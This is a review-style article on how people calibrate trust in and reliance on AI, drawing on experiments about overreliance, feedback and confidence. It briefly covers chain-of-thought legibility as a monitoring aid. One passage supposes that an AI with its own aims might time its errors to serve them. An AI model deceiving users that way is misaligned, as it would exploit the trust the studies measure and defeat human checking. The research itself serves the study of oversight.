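# Learning to work with AI: how people calibrate trust, and whether early habits affect long-run safety

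## Trust, reliance and the question of early habits

Researchers who study reliance look at how people decide whether to use, check or reject the output of an automated system. The subject grew out of human factors, the study of how people operate machines, and its early cases were autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. Recent experiments mostly concern artificial intelligence, either software that recommends a decision or chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which answer questions in fluent prose.

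People are forming their working habits with AI while they can still read and check much of its output. A patient user can often find a chatbot's mistakes. Later systems may do longer and harder work, less of which people can follow, and people will bring their existing habits to those systems. These habits could make later systems safer to use, but they could also do harm if a few years of good results mostly teach people to stop checking.

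### Trust and what people do with it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's standard definition of trust. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with AI means whether a person uses, checks or rejects an output.

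In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system influence trust, trust influences the intention to use the system, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because starting it takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who has had bad experiences with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge may distrust the program but keep basing sentences on it, either for lack of an alternative or to pass on some of the responsibility.

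*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found something similar among students through interviews and think-aloud sessions. The students trusted human experts more but relied on AI more, apparently because social barriers made the experts harder to approach. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, people made a decision, discussed it with an AI and decided again. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance, with a coefficient of 0.21. The coefficient for people's initial decision was 0.48. So trust matters, but it leaves a lot of behaviour unexplained. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how people rely on AI without changing how much they trust it.

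This makes trust questionnaires a poor guide to whether someone is using AI well. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure skill with AI, treats a trust score as useful only if we also know whether the person's trust changes with evidence about the system and whether their actions fit the risk of the task.

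Behaviour is easier to observe than attitude, but chat transcripts record only some of it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot user had replied to a checkable answer. Users visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. In the other 71.3% they continued without doing so, though some may have looked the answer up elsewhere.

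### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Two kinds of failure were familiar before modern AI: overreliance on automation, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, and neglect of it, which they called disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its crew failed to step in after a navigation fault, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

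Researchers on AI now usually apply the same idea to one output at a time. An output is right or wrong, and a person accepts or rejects it, which gives four cases. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024), in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of research on generative AI, lay them out in much this way:

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
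| **AI output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The matching term for attitudes is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See add that trust has low resolution when it barely changes as a system gets much better or much worse. They also consider how specific trust is. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally to tidy up an email and to cite case law is treating two very different abilities as one, and their trust may be about right on average but wrong for both tasks.

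A person whose trust is well calibrated can still be classed as overrelying on AI. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time on some task, the AI is right 99.999% of the time, and the person is unsure. Accepting the AI's answer is clearly sensible, but if that answer happens to be wrong, the choice counts as overreliance when reliance is judged by outcome. The alternative is to judge the strategy, by asking whether the person accepted the AI's answer where they could expect it to do better than they would. Passi and colleagues think this suits generative AI better, since its outputs are often partly right and there may be no answer key. However, this approach depends heavily on the person's mental model, their working picture of what a system can do and where it fails.

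Researchers also disagree about whether a person has relied on an AI when both independently reach the same wrong answer. Among the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the scheme in the table, which counts this as overreliance. Another ten looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, which excluded shared mistakes. The remaining two classified the AI's influence as helpful or harmful. Two papers can therefore report different overreliance rates for identical behaviour, so it helps to know which scheme each used before comparing their rates.

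### Why more trust isn't the aim

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and either accepts it or gives their own instead. Their own answers are right half the time. If they accept every AI answer, they score 80.

Ruth accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, which gives her 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones. She answers the other 12 questions herself and gets six right. Her score is 78, slightly lower than the 80 she would have scored by accepting every answer unread.

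Omar accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, he accepts 76 right answers and eight wrong ones. He answers the other 16 himself and gets eight right, which brings his score to 84.

Ruth accepted 88 answers in all and Omar 84, so the overall amount of reliance was nearly the same. What differed was which answers they rejected. Rejecting a right answer swaps a certain point for an even chance of one, which costs half a point on average, and rejecting a wrong answer gains half a point:

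score = 80 + ½ × (wrong answers rejected) − ½ × (right answers rejected)

Ruth rejected four wrong answers and eight right ones, while Omar rejected twelve wrong answers and four right ones. Because the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one, a person does better than accepting everything only if they reject wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones. Ruth's rate for wrong answers was twice her rate for right ones, and Omar's was twelve times his. With an AI that gets 95 of 100 answers right, the ratio would have to be more than nineteen, so even Omar would do better to accept everything. A person's judgement can therefore stop adding anything just because the system has improved, even if the judgement is as good as before.

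Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove a related result for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one. Someone who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones can at best expect to match the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and they accept 70% of its answers, they can expect to be right 58% of the time. Someone who accepted the same share but chose perfectly which answers to accept would be right every time, and someone who chose as badly as possible would be right 40% of the time.

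Counting errors can also point to the wrong remedy. Sixteen of Ruth's 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong answers, but rejecting more answers would lower her score further if she were no better at telling which ones were wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams score below the AI alone, which suggests underreliance, yet most of their errors come from accepting bad advice.

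They address this by splitting the loss into two parts. They first calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get by seeing both the person's answer and the AI's and choosing between them. They then calculate the best score an ideal decision-maker could get if it had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real participants did when the two answers differed. The gap between those two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases. Urging people to trust the AI more, or to be more sceptical of it, addresses the first loss and can leave the second unchanged.

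The calculations treat every mistake as equally bad. If one kind of error does far more harm than the rest, it can make sense to check or reject many correct answers in order to catch it. This is why Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs instead of counting errors.

### Legible systems

How well people can spot an AI system's wrong answers depends on what they know and on what the system shows them. A system is legible to the extent that people can read its reasoning and actions well enough to predict, check and correct them. An answer with a link to its source or a full set of worked steps is more legible than an answer alone. For an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task, the equivalent is a record of its actions that a person can realistically read in full.

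Wording can make an answer look easier to check than it is. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the chatbot answers in their sample appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, while 1.33% contained a web address.

Researchers have tried to measure legibility, mostly for the chain of thought, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score this text from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Five models from 2025 averaged at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage on hard problems they had solved. Neither score measures whether the text is faithful to the process that produced the answer.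 Emmons and colleagues also warn that new training methods or model designs could eliminate the readable text.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models longer and longer portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. Across twelve strong models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less helpful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, although the third most accurate ranked first. Because the readers were small AI models, this is indirect evidence about human readers. The study also left out proprietary models such as GPT-5, whose makers show researchers and users only summaries of the reasoning.

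### From one person's experience to later systems

The argument that early habits matter for safety rests on a chain of causes that can pass on bad habits as easily as good ones. Experience with AI shapes how far people trust it, and for what. Trust shapes how closely they check its work, and with repetition, checking or not checking becomes a habit. Habits spread from person to person and become norms, which are shared expectations about how people should use and check AI and how AI should behave. Through carry-over, the use of habits learned with one AI system when working with another, those norms affect how many of the later systems' errors people catch.

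Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and others in which people quickly came to rely too much on highly reliable automation and relied too little on weak automation. Passi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's mental models of generative AI form early and have long-term effects. This is the main reason to think that early experience deserves special attention. But Raees and Papangelis found little work on how reliance develops over time, and 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

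Experiments also support the idea that trust affects how much people check an AI's work. But most of this evidence comes from single sessions, so calling the resulting behavior a habit goes beyond the data.

The experiments that come closest to testing whether habits become norms are about manners. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of whether the way people treat AI affects how they treat each other. In one set of experiments, a total of 1,261 participants worked with GPT-4, but some believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI made blunter demands of it and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small (0.24 standard deviations), and Gu and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how long such effects last or how large they are outside the laboratory. This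 is decent evidence that behaviour learned with AI can carry over into another setting, but it doesn't show whether habits of checking AI output carry over too, or whether changes in one person's behaviour lead to norms that many people share.

The last step, from norms to later systems, rests on argument. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that current AI behaviour may persist in later models, partly because users object when familiar behaviour changes and partly because public expectations make some changes harder to make. For example, if people broadly know that chatbots are politically impartial, a company or government that wanted a partisan one would have to break a visible standard. The essay is about how AI behaves, so it applies to people's checking habits only by analogy. Forethought leaves open how strong the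 influence of public norms will be, and notes that user habituation applies only to existing uses of AI, while the most important uses may not have begun.

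## How people decide whether to accept an AI's answer

People with access to an AI decide whether to ask it a question, and whether to think about the problem first. They then decide how closely to read the answer and whether to check it, and they vary in how confident they are in the result. The evidence on these steps comes from experiments, and in most of those experiments researchers controlled when the AI was right.

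### Asking the AI

Slides for the ORIGen Workshop give a simple model of the choice to rely on an AI. Let Pm be a person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, Ph their estimate of the chance that they would be right themselves, R the reward for a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one. Then:

value of relying on the AI = Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L

value of relying on oneself = Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L

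The difference between the two is (Pm − Ph) × (R + L). Someone who follows the model therefore relies on the AI whenever they think it is more likely than they are to be right. Higher stakes increase the difference without changing which option is better. But in experiments, higher stakes do change what people choose, perhaps because people then estimate the two chances more carefully.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had a chatbot beside each puzzle that they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the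 chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

People opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. Participants consulted the AI much more often in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Those experiments asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. With no money at stake, participants consulted the AI on more than five of the six questions. The model predicts that people will consult the AI more on such questions, since few people remember these details, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

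Whether people rely on AI also depends on the subject. Matej Hrkalovic et al. (2026) describe mixed findings on social and relational decisions, including some studies in which people distrusted AI and did not rely on it. Sometimes people don't choose whether to use AI, because a search engine or writing program shows them an AI answer they didn't request.

### Thinking first

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using an AI's answer. In cognitive offloading, a person hands part of a task to the AI but keeps thinking about it. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Surrender is probably less likely when someone has thought about the problem beforehand, since an error is easier to notice when it conflicts with what they expected.

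Mouse and keyboard records offer some support for this. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people doing three tasks with a chatbot. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by counting the planted errors that ended up in each person's work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot.

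They then looked for 10- to 60-second stretches of activity that correlated with high or low overreliance. In the summary and trip tasks, some people with low overreliance began by scrolling through the task page and reading it. This pattern never appeared in the groups with high overreliance. One participant with a low overreliance score reported having "a rough outline in my mind". This is a correlation, though, and may simply reflect that careful people both read the task first and catch more errors later.

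### Reading and accepting the answer

In the logs, people also differed in how they handled the chatbot's text. In the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, and didn't edit the text. People with low overreliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the ranking task, some people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for every item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others, whose overreliance was low, read its answer at the start and then did the ranking themselves. Some of these patterns are based on very few people (the constant switching came from a group of seven).

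In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chatbot followed 92.7% of its correct advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. These last two figures include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

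The 79.8% probably overstates how far the chatbot led people astray. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the bad advice would have reached the same answer without it. The fall of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, although it understates the effect on people who asked the chatbot.

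In a second experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people use the chatbot more often, and there was no reliable sign that it changed how well they told right advice from wrong. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people under time pressure solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

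### Checking it

Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online for their third experiment. To encourage care, they gave roughly half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group. It also accepted slightly more of the right advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

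The careful group rejected wrong advice at 5.4 times the rate at which they rejected right advice, compared with 1.6 times for the other group. So they became more discerning rather than just more suspicious, but they still followed more than half of the wrong advice. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

People can doubt an AI's answer and still miss the error. In Liu and colleagues' logs, nine people with high overreliance in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed and retyped follow-up questions. One of their questions was "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant described arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me". These people checked by asking the system that had made the mistake. Liu and colleagues had also instructed it to defend its errors, which made this kind of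 checking especially unlikely to work.

Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave looked at cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2% of these, the person followed the advice, which Shaw and Nave classed as cognitive surrender. In 19.7% the person rejected it and answered correctly, and in the remaining 7.1% the person rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong. This classification doesn't measure how much people thought about the chatbot's answer. Someone who argued with the chatbot for five minutes before being persuaded would count as having surrendered, just like someone who pasted in its first reply.

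### Confidence, and saying "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer, a choice that Marcoccia and colleagues studied in five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Every experiment used the same six questions about film details, chosen because the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. Participants could say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and received nothing for declining.

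Here is how often people declined:

| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: AI answers live, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: prepared AI answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: stakes repeated at each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
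| 4: AI answers shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When the AI was available, people almost stopped answering "I don't know", even if they had not asked for its advice. They also answered fewer questions correctly. With no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that, as well as supplying answers people lacked, the AI must therefore have led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right on their own.

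Money helped a little. In the second and third experiments it made people consult the AI less often (in the third, the average fell from 5.27 times out of six to 4.53). With AI available, it raised accuracy from 11% to 16% in the third experiment and from 7% to 14% in the fourth, but it made no real difference in those experiments for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found that the AI reduced "I don't know" answers about as much with money at stake as without it.

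The payments show how much money people lost by saying "I don't know" less often when they had AI. In the third experiment, people without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, and answered "I don't know" to the other 41%. They lost about three cents on average over the six questions. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so by their own estimate answering usually made sense. But they were right only 17% of the time. With no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

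Shaw and Nave found a smaller effect of the same kind. In their first experiment, people with the chatbot reported 77.0% confidence and people without it 65.3%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who had more of the faulty puzzles. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer before learning whether it was right, and the average was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions before and after seeing AI advice. In some contexts, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

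This matters for checking, because people have little reason to look again at an answer they feel sure of.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

Most of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the subject. In *Under what influence*, however, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies of clinicians making medical diagnoses, with about 15,000 decisions. The paper reports 330 clinicians in total, but the groups it describes add up to 314. The clinicians read knee scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. For each case, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was right in 70% to 80% of cases.

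The clinicians' main error was underreliance on the AI. They changed their minds in only 8% of cases. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, the odds that they kept their own diagnosis were about twice the odds that they switched to the correct one. They made the opposite error, dropping a correct diagnosis for wrong advice, much less often.

Radiologists reading knee scans were the most likely to keep their own answer when the AI disagreed, with odds of about seven to one. This may have reduced their average accuracy very little. They were right 79% of the time before seeing any advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would have been right in only about 51% of disagreements, so a radiologist who could not tell when the AI was right would have gained almost nothing by deferring to it.

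Expertise made a clear difference in the heart study. Novices who saw the AI's advice without an explanation changed a quarter of their diagnoses, and their odds of being right roughly doubled. Experts changed 6%, and their improvement was too small to distinguish from none. But in the endoscopy study, which supplied most of the clinicians and decisions, specialists changed 8% of their diagnoses and trainees 9%. So expertise can protect people from bad advice, but in the heart study it did so partly by making them less likely to accept any advice, good or bad. Campagner and colleagues also tested many subgroups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

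The procedure may partly explain why these results differ from those of the puzzle and film experiments. Every clinician had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot straight away. Most of the AI advice was also simulated, and the cases were old, so no patient was waiting for the result.

Doctors aren't the only people who are reluctant to take advice, and the reluctance isn't limited to advice from AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving further would have made them more accurate. Participants in their own experiments deferred almost completely, which is unusual by that standard.

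### Whether planted errors are a fair test

Experiments full of planted errors could make AI advice look much more harmful than it usually is. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the AI in the film experiments was wrong almost every time. People who use good AI systems for ordinary questions see far fewer errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their six questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, all the models failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

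Shaw and Nave's own figures support this. People solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, that averages about 51%, slightly better than the 45.8% people solved alone. If they had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved about 67%, while copying every answer would have given them 90%. With a chatbot that good, failing to ask it would have lowered their scores more than any other habit.

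The objection also affects how we should interpret the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the advice was so unreliable, and someone whose chatbot usually gets facts right has some reason to expect another right answer. Some of their deference was therefore reasonable, even though it led to wrong answers. Probably not all of it was, since an incentive of a few cents made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when the advice was just as bad, so at least some of them could have used more judgement than they did.

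Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed 56 studies and concluded that research on reliance largely neglects realistic decisions. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, say evaluations in medicine often miss when AI is and isn't useful to clinicians. More realistic studies wouldn't necessarily find that people rely on AI more appropriately, however. People at work may have colleagues to ask and a reputation to protect, but they may also have deadlines. Liu and colleagues suggest that in high-stakes work some people might defer to an AI to shield themselves from blame.

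Planted errors are still useful for finding out what people do when an AI is wrong, which matters most for safety. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed 79.8% of the AI's wrong answers. At that rate, people using an AI that is wrong on 5% of questions would accept about four wrong answers for every hundred questions they ask. If the AI were wrong half the time, they would accept about 40.

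The estimate of four assumes that people would catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. They might not, because someone who meets one wrong answer in twenty has less reason to look for errors than someone who meets one in two. Marcoccia and colleagues leave a similar question open, since nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

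## How trust changes with experience and feedback

Suppose an AI gets one answer in twenty wrong. Someone who checks all of its first twenty answers has a 36% chance of finding no mistakes. If they notice only one in five of the mistakes it makes, the chance is 82%. To learn how reliable the AI is, they need to see many answers and find out which ones were wrong.

Ground-truth feedback, which means learning from an independent source whether an answer was correct, is often hard to get. It comes easily in some kinds of work, such as programming, where people can run the code. But Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to spot errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear. A failed job application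 has many possible causes besides the chatbot's advice, and many questions about politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

### Errors people see and errors they miss

One can picture trust as a running count of right and wrong answers. In statistics, a Beta distribution does this job. Someone whose belief about an AI is Beta(8, 2) expects it to perform as if they had seen eight right answers and two wrong ones, so they expect it to be right 80% of the time. New answers change the estimate like this:

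expected accuracy = (8 + right answers seen) ÷ (10 + all answers seen)

If the AI now makes five errors in a row and the person sees them all, expected accuracy falls to 8/15, or 0.53. If the person misses the errors and leaves them out of the count, it stays at 0.80. Worse, if the person mistakes the five wrong answers for right ones, it rises to 13/15, or 0.87.

Even when people see the errors, they may adjust their estimates more slowly than the formula prescribes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images with a simulated AI whose accuracy was fixed for each task. Their estimates of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but about half as fast as this kind of calculation prescribes. In the example, half the movement would leave expected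 accuracy at about 0.67 after five visible errors.

Slow adjustment is reasonable when someone has long experience with the same system doing the same task. Someone who has seen 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones expects 80% accuracy, and five more errors should lower that only to 76%. But the people in this experiment also carried their estimates from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. When someone's estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, they started the next with an estimate three or four points higher.

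People can also overreact to errors. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which a few visible errors reduced people's trust more than was justified.

Users who miss errors overestimate an AI's accuracy, and more experience doesn't fix this. Out of 100 answers from an AI that is right 80% of the time, 20 are wrong. A user who notices one error in five sees four of them, so the AI looks right 96% of the time. An AI that is right 95% of the time would look right 99% of the time to the same user, so a difference of 15 percentage points would look like three. Reading another thousand answers in the same way would only make the user more confident in the 96% estimate.

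### Experiments with good and bad advisers

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI is by talking to it. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that the students did no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The students were warned that the chatbot might not always be correct.

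The first four conversations gave the chatbot a track record. Depending on the student's group, hidden instructions made it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of them. In every group, it agreed with the student's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and Jones and colleagues recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

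After every conversation, students in the first experiment learned the correct answer. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody received this feedback. In the third, the researchers assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, and to discuss the questions with the chatbot or just see its answer as a one-line hint. Here is the share of people who switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation:

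| Experiment | Feedback | Chatbot had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: students unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: students sure of their answer, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: students sure of their answer, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, people followed the reliable chatbot far more than the unreliable one. Without it, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance). The third experiment is the most convincing because it used random assignment and the students were so sure of their answers. In the first two experiments, participants were close to guessing on the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, students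 began with an average confidence of 95%, and the estimate for chance was about 3%. So a chatbot that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded nearly half of them to give up an answer they knew.

Feedback also made students in this experiment more likely to accept a wrong answer. The chatbot's fifth answer was always wrong, and it persuaded 67% of the students who had learned that the first four were right, compared with 38% of those who had received the same four answers without learning that they were right. It is reasonable to follow a source with a perfect record, but accurate feedback on a reliable system also leaves people more exposed to its rare errors. A good track record therefore can't replace checking where one mistake would do serious harm.

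Shaw and Nave had combined feedback with money. Jones and colleagues varied only the feedback, and their results suggest that feedback can improve how people rely on AI without extra money.

In the first experiment, though, students who had met the always-wrong chatbot learned from the feedback that its advice was bad, but they couldn't tell error from deception. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. This could matter a good deal with a system that had aims of its own, because its mistakes might come where they served those aims.

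### Doubts that don't last

Students who received no feedback could still partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with a student, the always-right chatbot changed the student's mind 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53% of the time. Students therefore resisted a fair amount of bad advice, but it didn't make them warier of the chatbot later, and by the fifth conversation the two chatbots were equally persuasive. In the exit survey, these students rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect somewhat more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have vaguely sensed that it was unreliable, but not strongly enough to change what they did.

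People's own knowledge can partly substitute for feedback, but only when they are confident in it. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all their experiments in which the chatbot's record could not have revealed whether its answer was right. They estimate that for people who had been 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbot was only about one percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the earlier point about whom people consult and why, since a person who is 90% confident has less reason to ask.

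Older experiments with human advice had more hopeful results. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people to guess the dates of historical events and gave them an adviser's estimate with a range. People learned which advisers were good without being told the answers. They could spot an implausible date, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, or a range so wide, such as a thousand years, that the adviser clearly didn't know. Two-choice questions offer no such clues, and a chatbot can give a fluent explanation for a bad answer. Participants in Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) instead came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works well for people who are usually right themselves.

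Jones and colleagues chose questions so that each student had been wrong on half of them, which kept students from judging the chatbot by how often it agreed with them. In everyday use, someone who knows a subject well could learn something from that agreement, so an expert at work would probably not fail to learn as completely as the students in these experiments did. The result seems a fair guide to how people learn when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

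*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured people's reliance on AI by how similar their written responses were to the AI text they had been shown. People who relied more on the AI were afterwards more confident both in it and in themselves, although they had not checked its output thoroughly and missed key information. This is a correlation, and people who were already confident may have borrowed more. But if reliance does raise confidence, someone who gets no feedback could come to trust an AI more just by using it.

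### A high starting point

People deferred to the chatbot from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it at first and defer once it had proved itself. In the first experiment, when students disagreed with the chatbot that was right half the time, they deferred to it in 77% of cases in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth, as they learned about its mistakes. The figure for the always-wrong chatbot fell from 56% to 35%, while the figure for the always-right chatbot rose from 80% to 95%. In the second experiment, where nobody learned about mistakes, deference did not change systematically in any group.

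Jones and colleagues conclude that people lose trust in chatbots rather than gain it. This is mostly right, but their fourth experiment gives some evidence that trust can also rise. Chatbots won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, and those with a perfect record won 90% in the fifth, but this increase was not reliable. However, the chatbots had argued for the truth more often in the first conversation than in the fifth, which made them more persuasive in the first. A fairer comparison, which Jones and colleagues added afterwards, shows a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record may well increase trust, but trust starts so high that it has little room to grow.

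If people begin by trusting a system and wait for evidence against it, the errors they find affect their trust much more than the successes do. They will then keep their initial trust in an AI whose errors are hard to notice, whether or not the AI deserves it.

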